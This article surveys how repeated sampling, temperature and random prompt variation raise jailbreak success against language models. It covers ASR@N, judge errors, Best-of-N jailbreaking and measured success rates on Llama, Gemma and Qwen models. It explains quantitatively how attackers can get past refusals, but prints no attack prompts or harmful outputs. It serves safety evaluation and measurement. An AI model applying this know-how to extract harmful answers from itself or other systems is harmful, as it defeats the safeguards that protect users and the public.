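# Repeated sampling and prompt variation in jailbreak tests of language models

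## How a model samples its answer and how attack success is counted

In safety tests of language models, repeated sampling means sending a model the same harmful request many times and keeping any answer it should have refused to give. Prompt variation means changing the request slightly on each attempt. Repetition can work because software picks each word of a chat model's answer partly at random, so the model may refuse a request on one try and answer it on another. A tester who sends each request only once will miss such cases, and how many depends on how the random choice works and what the tester counts as a success.

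### Tokens, scores and temperature

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The software draws one token from this next-token distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025, *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*).

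Temperature, written T, is a number by which the software divides every score before the softmax. A token i with score z_i then has the probability

exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 the model's own probabilities apply. A higher temperature shrinks the gaps between scores and flattens the distribution, and a lower one sharpens it. Nobody can divide by zero, so at temperature 0 the software simply takes the highest-scoring token every time, which is where the formula ends up as T shrinks. This is greedy decoding.

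Suppose that the fate of a harmful request hangs on one token and that only two candidates matter, one that opens a refusal and one that opens a compliant answer. If the refusal token scores higher by a gap d, the softmax gives compliance a probability of 1/(1 + exp(d/T)). With d = 9.2 the temperature makes an enormous difference:

| Temperature | d/T | Chance of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | about 1 in 100 |
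| 1 | 9.2 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 18.4 | about 1 in 100 million |
| towards 0 | grows without limit | vanishes |

By the same formula, a request with a gap of only 0.1 has about a 47% chance of compliance at temperature 1. A greedy test can't distinguish this request from the one with a gap of 9.2, because the model refuses both at temperature 0.

Real models can begin a refusal or an answer in many ways. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) therefore sums the exponentiated first-token scores of all listed refusal openers, does the same for the compliance openers, and takes the difference between the logarithms of the two sums. At temperature 1, this margin can replace d in the formula, which then gives the compliance openers' share of the two groups' combined probability.

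### Why the opening tokens settle most refusals

The example treats one early token as decisive, which is a fair approximation for ordinary chat models. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call this pattern "shallow safety alignment". Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of 330 harmful instructions. Even the base model, which has had no safety training, will mostly continue a refusal once one has begun. It gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions on its own, but when the researchers began its answer with a stock refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase.

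Qi and colleagues also compared the base and safety-trained models token by token along harmful answers. The models' next-token distributions differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that. In repeated sampling, a random draw that misses the refusal phrase can therefore lead to a continuation that safety training has barely affected.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer an explanation of why training mostly adjusts the tokens that start a refusal. Once a refusal is under way, the base model already gives its likely continuation a high probability, so training has little left to correct there. Their proof assumes that late tokens are almost certain. In the two Llama models they measured, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening but stayed well short of certainty, so the theorem describes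 only a tendency in real models.

Newer models show the same pattern. *SDialog* (2025), a toolkit paper, reports that Llama-3 8B Instruct gives the token "I" a first-token probability of 0.95 on harmful requests. The other 5% includes some refusals, since a refusal can also begin with "Sorry". On harmless requests, the most likely first token is "Here", at only 0.26. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, studied seven open-weight models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-12B. A simple classifier using a model's internal activity at the last token of the prompt could predict almost perfectly whether the greedy answer would be a refusal, so the prompt sets the odds before the model samples any token.

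However, an answer that lacks the usual refusal opening can still be a refusal. When Howard and colleagues sampled Qwen2.5-7B at temperature 2 on requests that it refuses under greedy decoding, 43% of the answers diverged from the greedy answer's opening within four tokens. About half of those still refused, in different words.

One limit of the early-token account is that developers can train refusal to extend past the first few tokens of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged training method that, averaged over three models, suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 of the answer 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training did.

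The other is that reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, so the outcome can change at many more points. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) drew five chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts in four open models, and then five final answers from each chain. Holding the chain fixed removed much of the variation between refusing and complying. In one distilled model (a small model trained on a larger one's output), a single sentence could change the outcome. For one harmful request, two slightly different wordings of the opening sentence of reasoning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00, on a scale from 0 to 1, over 15 continuations each. In GPT-OSS-20B the outcome developed more gradually. The two-candidate formula still describes each draw in a reasoning model, but no single gap d describes the whole request.

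### Why temperature 0 is not fully deterministic

On real servers, greedy decoding often returns different text for the same prompt, although in principle the text should be the same every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) traces the main cause to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, whereas 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size affects how the chip splits up its sums. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, so a user who resends a request may get slightly different scores.

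He and his colleagues asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, for 1,000 answers to a harmless question about the physicist Richard Feynman, all at temperature 0. They got 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With new arithmetic routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. These routines are slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, they increased the time for a job from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, an open-source server program, that builds on the same work. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM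 Inference* reports that the number and version of the graphics chips also change answers at temperature 0.

This variation matters less for refusals than the figure of 80 texts suggests. Rounding can change a greedy choice only where the two leading scores nearly tie, and a gap of 9.2 is much too large for that. A split at the 103rd token also comes too late to undo a refusal that began at the first. Changes at temperature 0 probably occur mainly on borderline requests, and perhaps more often in reasoning models, where a small early difference can grow over a long chain of thought. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) found a non-zero flip rate (the share of requests whose label changes between repeated runs) at temperature 0, though part of it came from the judge that assigned the labels.

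### Jailbreaks, judges and ASR@N

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to comply with a harmful request that it would normally refuse. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define an attack on a prompt as any transformation of the original request, including one that leaves it unchanged. Resampling, which sends the same request many times, therefore counts as an attack. They recommend it as the baseline that more elaborate methods should beat.

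The judge is the person or model that decides whether an answer is harmful. Most judges answer yes or no. Larsen's judge uses three labels (refuse, partly comply, comply), which distinguish a hedged, partial answer from a full one.

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) is one of two benchmarks that supply many of the requests and judges in this field. It contains 510 harmful behaviours: 200 standard text requests, 100 requests for copyrighted material, 100 that come with a passage of context and 110 that come with an image. An automatic classifier judges the answers. The standard procedure uses greedy decoding, so its success rates do not reflect the randomness of sampling.

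*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) provides 313 forbidden prompts and a rule for scoring the answers. A refusal scores 0, and any other answer scores the average of its ratings for specificity and convincingness, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. On average, the rule scored answers 0.01 higher than human labellers did, while a search for refusal phrases scored them 0.48 higher.

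Attack success rate at N attempts, or ASR@N, is the share of harmful requests that get at least one harmful answer within N attempts. For n requests it is

ASR@N = (1/n) × (number of requests with at least one answer judged harmful in N attempts).

ASR@100 is the percentage of requests that get at least one harmful answer in 100 attempts. If each of 50 requests gets 99 refusals and one harmful answer, ASR@100 is 100%, even though 99% of the answers were refusals. The per-attempt success probability, p, is the chance that a single attempt at a single request succeeds. If p stays fixed and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

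Published comparisons have used different values of N for different methods. One well-known study reported 89% success on a Llama 2 model for a method that varies the generation settings, against 31% for a method that optimises a string added to the prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the 89% was measured with 392 answers per request and the 31% with one, so the two figures don't show which method is stronger.

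A large N also magnifies the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, will flag at least one in a hundred of them about 63% of the time. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how far this can go. They sent 50 unchanged harmful requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat, 100 times each, and scored the answers in several ways:

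| Judge | ASR@100 |
|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B following StrongREJECT's instructions | 50% |
| Informal reading by a researcher | about 42% |

Some of the answers that passed the phrase search were incoherent text containing a few words from the request. The 50% figure is uncertain because the test used one small, old model and nobody had validated the Qwen3 judge for the task. Even so, a reported ASR@100 means little unless the reader knows who or what judged the answers.

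### The draw of the prompt and the draw of the answer

Chance can enter a jailbreak test at two points before the answer is judged. The attacker may make a new random change to the request on each attempt. The software then samples the answer token by token from the distribution that the prompt produces, and temperature controls only this second step.

| | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
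| Same request each time | Nothing varies except server rounding | Only the answer varies |
| Request altered each time | The prompt varies, and the answer follows from it | Both vary |

Beyer and colleagues describe any attack by how many answers it samples from each prompt it tries. Plain resampling uses the same prompt for every attempt. Best-of-N jailbreaking, a method that John Hughes and colleagues published in December 2024, samples one answer from each of N independently altered prompts. Its ASR@N at temperature 1 therefore reflects both the alterations and the repeated sampling, so a high figure alone does not show whether the alterations helped or whether the extra tries would have been enough.

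Separating the effect of the prompt from the effect of random sampling takes several answers from each of several prompts. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) proposes a design of this kind, in which testers generate a set of attack prompts, run each one repeatedly from a clean start and record how often it succeeds. If some prompts nearly always work and others never do, the choice of prompt matters most. If every prompt works equally rarely, an attacker would do just as well by resending one of them. The question is how much an attacker gains by repeating the exact request at temperature 0 and at temperature 1, and how much more they gain by making a small random change to it.

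## What probability theory says about repeating and varying a request

If a tester resamples the same request N times, the chance of at least one success depends only on N and p, the probability that a single attempt succeeds. If the tester varies the prompt instead, each variant has its own p, and the average over the variants replaces the original request's p. Variation therefore helps only when the variants succeed more often on average than the original request.

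### Repeating one request

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N, because all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N. For small p, this is close to 1 − exp(−Np), which depends only on the product of N and p. A request with p = 0.0001 has about a 5% chance of at least one success in 500 attempts. An attacker would need about 6,900 attempts to reach 50%, or about 690 if p were ten times as large.

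Feng, Liu and colleagues state the independence assumption explicitly in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026). They treat each attempt as a fresh run of three steps: the attacker produces a prompt, the language model answers it, and a judge labels the answer. The p in the formula covers all three steps, so it includes the judge's mistakes. Independence is a reasonable assumption for separate chats with an unchanging model. It fails if the provider blocks an account after a few refusals, or if the model can see the earlier attempts.

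Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, derived the same formula and compared it with records of Best-of-N attacks on 159 requests. For each individual request, the chance that every attempt would fail shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. The success rate over the whole set followed a different curve because p differs from request to request.

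### Repetition at temperature 0

Exact greedy decoding gives each prompt a single possible answer. If that answer is harmful, p is 1 and the first attempt succeeds. If it is a refusal, p is 0, so 1 − (1 − p)^N is 0 for every N. The attacker therefore learns nothing new from repeating the prompt, as long as the judge always gives the same text the same label.

Server rounding can give a borderline request a p strictly between 0 and 1 even at temperature 0. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) also traces this rounding to batching. Higher numerical precision mostly removes the effect. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, answers computed with 32-bit numbers hardly varied across 12 combinations of hardware and batch size.

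Where rounding varies, repeated attempts may not be independent. Requests sent while the server is equally busy could end up in batches of the same size and get the same rounding, so 500 repeats might amount to far fewer independent tries. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent unaltered text requests 500 times at temperature 0, and the success rate stayed flat for every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro.

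### A fresh variant on each attempt

Suppose now that the attacker alters the request at random before each attempt and takes one answer from each altered version. Write p_v for the success probability of variant v, and w_v for the probability that the attacker's procedure produces it. The chance that one attempt succeeds is

m = Σ_v w_v p_v,

the mean of p over the variants. Each attempt draws a new variant in the same way, so every attempt has the same chance m and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success is therefore

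1 − (1 − m)^N.

This is the earlier formula with m in place of p. Variation works better than resampling the original if m is larger than the original's p, and worse if m is smaller. The spread of p among the variants doesn't affect the result. A method that makes some variants almost certain to succeed and others almost certain to fail does no better than one that gives every variant the same middling chance, provided the means are equal.

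The following table works this through for 500 attempts.

| What the attacker sends | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| The original each time, p = 0.0001 | 5% |
| A fresh variant each time; one in ten has p = 0.01, the rest have 0 | 39% |
| A fresh variant each time; all have p = 0.001 | 39% |
| The original each time, if its p were already 0.001 | 39% |
| One variant from the one-in-ten mix, picked at random and kept throughout | 10% |

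The attacker gains a great deal from the one-in-ten mix, even though nine variants out of ten are worse than the original, because the mean m is 0.001, ten times the original's p. When probabilities are small, raising the per-attempt chance tenfold has the same effect as making ten times as many attempts, so 5,000 plain repeats at p = 0.0001 would also give 39%. The ratio m/p is therefore a convenient measure of how much variation helps. If the original had p = 0.001, the ratio would be 1 and variation would add nothing.

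Variants of a real request do differ in p. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) created variants for small open models by adding random noise to the vectors that represent the words of a request. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a linear function of the model's internal activity at the end of the altered prompt explained 69% of the variation in log p between variants of the same request. Much of that variation is therefore determined before the model starts its answer.

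The result about spread is exact when the attacker draws variants at random, with repeats possible. It changes slightly when the attacker tries each variant on a fixed list once. *UpSkill* (2026), a paper on training models to solve problems in several distinct ways, gives the chance of success from trying each of k strategies once as 1 minus the product of their failure probabilities. For a given mean, that product is largest when all the probabilities are equal, so spread raises the chance of success. With two variants, one that always works and one that never does, trying both always succeeds, whereas two random draws succeed 75% of the time. For long lists of weak variants, the difference is negligible. A list of 500 with the one-in-ten mix gives 39.5%, against 39.4% for random draws.

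### Keeping one variant throughout

A randomly chosen variant has the same average p as before, so on the first attempt it does exactly as well as a fresh variant. The last row of the table shows 10% because an attacker who happened to pick a useless variant keeps using it on later attempts.

With one variant kept for all N attempts, the chance of failing every time is the average of (1 − p_v)^N over the variants. The function (1 − x)^N is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function's values is at least the function's value at the average:

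average of (1 − p_v)^N ≥ (1 − m)^N.

The left side is the probability that every attempt fails when one variant is reused, and the right side is that probability when each attempt uses a fresh variant. Fresh variants therefore do at least as well, and for two or more attempts they do strictly better unless every variant has the same p. With two attempts, the gap equals the variance of p among the variants. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies the same inequality to a set of test problems, where a larger variance in the success rate lowers an upper bound on the share of problems a model solves within k tries.

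In the worked example, the attacker picks a useful variant with probability 0.1 and then has about a 99% chance (1 − 0.99^500) of succeeding at least once in 500 attempts. With probability 0.9, the attacker picks a useless variant and all 500 attempts fail. The overall chance of success is just under 10%.

Intermediate plans fall in between. Biroli gives the general formula for N variants with M answers from each, in which the chance of success is

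1 − [average of (1 − p_v)^M]^N.

Setting M to 1 gives the fresh-variant formula, and setting N to 1 gives the result for a single variant used in every attempt. The formula gives the following results for the one-in-ten mix and 500 total attempts.

| Number of variants | Answers from each | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 39% |
| 50 | 10 | 38% |
| 10 | 50 | 33% |
| 5 | 100 | 28% |
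| 1 | 500 | 10% |

Taking ten answers per variant wastes few attempts here, because even a useful variant rarely succeeds more than once in ten. This comparison counts attempts, not computing time. As Biroli points out, another answer to a prompt that the server has already processed can take less computation than the first answer to a new prompt, so the best split between variants and repeats could differ if the budget were set in computing time.

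The difference between repeating and varying a request is greatest at temperature 0. Under exact greedy decoding, each variant always gets the same answer, so its p is 0 or 1, and m is the share of variants whose answer is harmful. If that share is 1 in 1,000, an attacker who sends 500 independently drawn variants has about a 39% chance of getting at least one harmful answer, compared with 0.1% for an attacker who draws one variant and repeats it any number of times.

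### Why the mean can rise when refusal is nearly certain

When a refusal is nearly certain, random changes to a request can make m larger than p, even though each change might strengthen the refusal as easily as weaken it. In that case p is close to zero and can rise much further than it can fall, so changes that are symmetric in the model's scores raise p more than they lower it.

Take the earlier two-token example at temperature 1, and write s for −d, the compliance token's score minus the refusal token's. Then

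p = 1/(1 + exp(−s)),

which is the logistic curve. At s = −9.2, p is about 0.0001. Raising s by 2 lifts p to about 0.00075, and lowering it by 2 cuts p to about 0.000014. The average of those two probabilities is 0.00038, nearly four times the original p, although the average score is still −9.2.

The logistic curve is convex where p is below one half, so Jensen's inequality applies again, and the average of p over the noisy scores is higher than p at the average score. Above one half the curve is concave, and the same noise lowers the average. This time, then, spread in the score helps the attacker when p is low, but only by raising m. For a given m, the spread does not affect the success of fresh variants.

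When p is near zero, it is close to exp(s), so adding normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to s multiplies the mean of p by about exp(σ²/2). The figures below are for a request at s = −9.2 and use the full logistic curve.

| Standard deviation of the noise | m | Chance of success in 500 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original request) | 0.0001 | 5% |
| 1 | 0.00017 | 8% |
| 2 | 0.0007 | 30% |
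| 3 | 0.005 | 91% |

These numbers are only an illustration, because the size of the noise was assumed rather than measured, and the last column shows how heavily the result depends on it. With a standard deviation of 2, the median variant is no better than the original, and about half of m comes from the most successful 2% of variants. A tester who tries 20 variants will probably miss that 2% entirely and then underestimate m.

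In an experiment by Biroli, shifting the noise added to prompts in one direction raised the rate of harmful answers more than an equal shift the opposite way lowered it. The experiment used 30 harmful requests to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with four noisy versions of each, and an automatic judge flagged 5.6% of the answers as harmful. When Biroli shifted the noise slightly in a direction that the model's internal activity linked to success, the rate rose to 16.4%. The opposite shift lowered it to 2.2%. Those two rates average 9.3%, well above the starting rate. Larger shifts in random directions left the rate at about 6%.

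The absolute rates are not very reliable. When Biroli checked 500 answers from a related run by hand, only 14% of those the judge had flagged were harmful. With a stricter judge, the rates were about a tenth as high, but shifting the noise still moved them in the expected directions.

Other evidence suggests that a single score is too simple. Under the logistic formula, p should change steeply with temperature when it is near the floor. Biroli reran the test at four other temperatures and found a weaker effect in both directions. A model in which temperature acts on only part of the barrier to compliance cut the prediction error by a factor of 3.7 to 7.5.

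Results from greedy decoding (temperature 0) give another reason for doubt. With noise of standard deviation 2, only about 2 variants in a million would lift a score of −9.2 above 0, so 500 varied attempts at temperature 0 would have about a 0.1% chance of at least one success, compared with 30% at temperature 1. Yet Hughes and colleagues found that Best-of-N jailbreaking was surprisingly little less effective at temperature 0 on text requests, though the loss varied between models. Either some real variations shift the score by much more than 2, or the one-score picture does not fit those models.

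### When variation makes the request less useful

An attempt succeeds only if the model understands the request, does not refuse, and gives an answer that the judge counts as harmful. So p is the probability that the model does not refuse multiplied by the probability that a non-refusing answer is harmful. Noise can raise the first probability and lower the second. In the illustration with standard deviation 2, m is about seven times p. If the same noise left only one variant in seven intelligible, that gain would disappear, and if it left fewer, the attacker would do better to resend the original.

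Biroli measured this trade-off in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct at six strengths of noise. From the weakest noise to the strongest, the median success rate per attempt was 0.1%, 0.5%, 2.9%, 4.5%, 3.2% and 3.9%. Biroli attributes the levelling out to noise destroying too much of the request. These figures come from the lenient judge, so some of the early rise may also be harmless text that it flagged by mistake. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the usable range of noise was narrow. A small increase took the median rate from 0 to 18%, and stronger noise made the answers no longer fluent.

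Changes that keep the meaning avoid most of this loss. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) tested rephrasing on programming problems, where success means a correct program and the same formulas apply. With ten attempts per problem, the best of three rephrasing methods raised the share of problems solved by 6.5% to 13.7% relative to plain resampling in four models. Picking the best of three methods overstates the gain somewhat, but a gain of this kind is possible only if rephrasing raised the mean chance of success on at least some of the problems.

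### Whether output entropy explains the gain

Hughes and colleagues propose a different explanation. They suggest that variations work because they "substantially increase the entropy of the effective output distribution", meaning the mixture of all answers that the model might give across all variants. Entropy measures how widely probability is spread over the possible outcomes. For outcomes with probabilities q_i it is

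H = −Σ_i q_i log₂ q_i,

in units of bits. It is 0 when one outcome is certain and greatest when all are equally likely.

If the only outcomes are "refusal" and "harmful answer", the hypothesis is true but adds nothing to the result about the mean, because entropy rises exactly when m does as long as m is below one half. For example, raising m from 0.0001 to 0.001 raises the entropy from about 0.0015 bits to 0.011 bits.

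Actual answers, however, come in many wordings, and entropy over wordings can change without affecting the probability of success, p. Higher entropy helps an attacker only when it shifts probability onto harmful answers. If a variation led a model to choose evenly among eight phrasings of a refusal instead of always using one, entropy would rise by 3 bits and p would stay the same. A variant that always gets the same harmful answer has an entropy of 0 and a p of 1.

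Correlations between entropy and attack success are hard to interpret. *Furina* (2026) reports that several quite different kinds of jailbreak raise both the entropy of a model's output and the attack success rate. Any attack that starts from a near-certain refusal and makes compliance somewhat likely has to raise the entropy, so the same correlation would appear even if higher entropy did nothing to cause the success.

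In a more direct test, Beyer and colleagues optimised a string added to the request to make the model's first token as unpredictable as possible, without rewarding harmful content. With 50 samples per request, this raised the success rate on Llama 3.1 8B from 46% to 84%. The unaltered request reached only 65% even with 1,000 samples. On Gemma 3 1B, repeated sampling raised the optimised prompts' success rate from 6% with one sample to 79% with 50.

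These results support the hypothesis for the first token, which often determines whether a model refuses or complies. But the same method reached a success rate of only 7% with 50 samples on a version of Llama 3 8B trained with circuit breakers, a defence meant to interrupt harmful answers as they form. The success rates alone don't show whether the optimisation failed to make the openings less predictable or the less predictable openings still led to harmless text.

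Temperature provides a cleaner test of whether more entropy always helps the attacker, since raising it increases the entropy of every next-token distribution. Beyer and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each unaltered request from Llama 3.1 8B and found that success peaked near temperature 1, then fell sharply at higher temperatures as the answers became incoherent. They also tried raising the entropy of later tokens as well as the first, but this brought no improvement and sometimes produced incoherent text too.

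## Measurements of refusal when the same request is repeated

To measure p for a request, a tester sends it unchanged many times and counts the harmful answers. More repeats allow the tester to detect rarer harmful answers. Five repeats will often reveal that a model refuses a request only some of the time, but if p = 0.001, they will produce no harmful answers more than 99 times in 100. The studies below use between five and 10,000 repeats.

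### How often the label changes

Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. A seed is the starting number for the software's random draws, so a new seed means a new draw. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled all 70,080 answers as refuse, partly comply or comply. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests received more than one label over the 20 runs.

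The flip rates at a fixed temperature, where only the seed changes, were lower:

| Temperature | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% | 4.9% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 12.7% | 9.9% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 17.2% | 11.3% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 23.6% | 12.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

Flip rates depend on the number of runs. If a request has a 1% chance of getting an unusual label on each run, its label will flip in about 5% of five-run tests and 18% of 20-run tests. A flip rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of runs, and it does not directly give the per-run probability p.

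The flips at temperature 0 come partly from server rounding and partly from the judge. Llama 3.1 8B returned exactly the same text on all five greedy runs for 73% of requests, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 18%. Larsen used these identical answers to check the judge, Haiku. It gave mixed labels to identical text for 1 of 643 Llama requests and 9 of 154 Qwen 2.5 requests, so at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0 came from the judge alone. The true number is probably higher, because the check works only where all five texts match. If Haiku's labels varied equally often on the rest of Qwen 2.5's answers, the judge would account for roughly 50 of the 81. Haiku ran at temperature 1, which probably made its labels less consistent.

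Many flips also involve no full compliance. Averaged over the four models, 24.9% of requests changed label at some point in the 20 runs. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the figure fell to 11.4%, which means 13.5% of requests moved only between refusing and partly complying. When Larsen counted partial answers as compliance, 17.8% of requests flipped.

The unstable requests were concentrated in ambiguous areas, especially copyright. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers shared a label. Of the 112 copyright requests, 89% were unstable, compared with 22% of those about hacking and none of the 15 about self-harm. Copyright requests also had the highest compliance rate, at 46%. Larsen attributes this to the models' uncertainty about whether reproducing protected text counts as harm. HarmBench, which supplied 385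 of the 876 requests, includes many copyright requests, so a test set without them would probably give noticeably lower flip rates.

Larsen also estimated how quickly an attacker could exploit this instability. For 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request, at least one of the 20 answers fully complied. Among these, the median expected number of attempts before the first full compliance was two. This median leaves out the harder cases. A request with a 0.1% chance of full compliance per attempt has about a 2% chance of producing any in 20 attempts, so nearly all such requests were missing from the 454.

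### Why flips can rise while compliance falls

Flips were generally most common at temperature 1, but full compliance was lowest there, at 3.0% of answers. Both can be true because a flip is any change of label, including from compliance to refusal.

Suppose a tester sends 100 requests five times each. At temperature 0, the model always answers six of them and always refuses the other 94, so the compliance rate is 6% and no request gets mixed results. At temperature 1, the model answers each of the six three times out of five, and it gives one partial answer to each of ten others. 16 requests now get mixed results, but only 18 of the 500 responses fully comply, or 3.6%.

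The two-token formula predicts that as the temperature rises from 0, p increases from 0 for a request that the model refuses under greedy decoding and decreases from 1 for a request that it answers. The total can rise or fall, depending on how many requests lie close to the boundary on each side.

Larsen instead suggests that answers at temperature 1 are less coherent and so fail to engage with the request. This may be part of the reason, but other experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, one of the same models, produced many usable harmful answers at temperature 1.

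Despite the flips, someone testing a model's usual behaviour can often rely on a single answer. On Llama 3.1 8B, a single greedy answer matched the majority label of five runs 98.7% of the time, and a single answer at temperature 1 matched it 90.3% of the time. The majority label can miss a successful attack, however, because an attacker needs only one harmful answer in the five runs.

### The 2023 experiments with decoding settings

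Researchers had seen several years earlier that decoding settings affect refusals. In *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (2023), Yangsibo Huang and colleagues got harmful answers from the open chat models of the time without changing the requests. They varied the temperature, up to 1, and two rules that restrict each draw to likely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total. They reported an 89% success rate on Llama 2 13B Chat, based on the attack's best result among 392 answers to each request, eight from each of 49 configurations.

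That figure mixes the effect of the settings with the effect of repetition. To separate the two, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same 100 requests, added temperatures of 1.5 and 2, and took 49 answers from every configuration. On the 13B model, a single answer succeeded about 20% of the time under all settings except the highest temperatures. But the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts rose clearly with temperature.

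The distribution of p across requests explains this. At higher temperatures, p fell for many requests but rose from practically zero to a small positive value for more of the others. If two requests have p = 0.4 and p = 0, the average is 0.2, and 49 attempts at each will almost certainly succeed on the first and never on the second. If a higher temperature changes the values to 0.3 and 0.1, the average is still 0.2, but 49 attempts at each will almost certainly succeed on both. A test with one answer per request can't detect this difference. Most of the 2023 result therefore came from drawing many answers, and the decoding settings helped mainly by raising p above practically zero for more requests.

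Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 unchanged requests from another benchmark to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each at temperature 2, and measured a success rate of 83%. The best of 17 published jailbreak methods had reached 88% on the same model, though with a different judge. The 83% probably overstates the danger. Many of the requests were harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues considered only one of the ten requests about political activities a clear violation of the policy it was meant to break. Very high temperatures also produce garbled text, which some judges misclassify as compliance, as Nguyen and colleagues saw on this model.

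### Fifty to a thousand repeats on newer models

Beyer and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that plain resampling can sometimes be effective, even with a modest number of attempts. On 100 unaltered HarmBench requests to Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate was 46% with 50 answers per request and 65% with 1,000.

An appendix to the paper covers four models and several temperatures. The results at temperature 1 were as follows, with greedy decoding for comparison:

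| Model | Greedy, 1 answer | 1 answer | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16% | 12% | 31% | 56% | 71% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 8% | 7% | 16% | 35% | 51% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 1% | 1% | 3% | 3% | 13% |
| Llama 2 7B with deeper refusal training | 0% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 9% |

For Llama 3.1 8B, the appendix gives 61% at temperature 0.7 and 71% at temperature 1, both with 1,000 answers, so the 65% in the main text is best read as approximate. The two specially defended models did much better. Even after 1,000 repeats, the judge found nothing harmful in the answers to about nine requests in ten. Plain resampling therefore looks much weaker against some models than others.

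The Llama 3.1 8B row also shows that p varies widely between requests. The success rate was 31% after ten attempts and 56% after 100. If every request had the same p, the rate after 100 attempts would have been about 98%. Some requests must therefore succeed within a few attempts, while others have a p far below 1 in 100.

Temperature had the same effect on Llama 3.1 8B as on the older Llama 2 model. The success rate was the same at temperatures of 0.7 and 1 for a single answer (12%) and for ten answers (31%), but after 100 answers it was 44% at 0.7 and 56% at 1. A tester who stopped at ten answers would have missed this difference.

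The judge is the main weakness of these figures. Two people checked 400 answers from the paper's other experiments that the judge had rated harmful. They agreed with only 59% of the ratings for answers produced by greedy decoding, and with 54% where just one of many sampled answers had been flagged. If every success at 1,000 repeats depended on a single flagged answer and the same 54% precision applied, the 65% would fall to about 35%. The real correction should be smaller, since a request with many flagged answers probably has at least one that is actually harmful. Even 35% would be about twice the uncorrected greedy rate.

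### Where higher temperatures stop helping

The peak that Beyer and colleagues found near temperature 1 occurred because the text broke down at higher temperatures. Howard and colleagues saw the same breakdown. With Llama 3.1 8B's default top-p setting, their detector classified 70.5% of answers as degenerate at temperature 1.5 and 99.97% at temperature 2.

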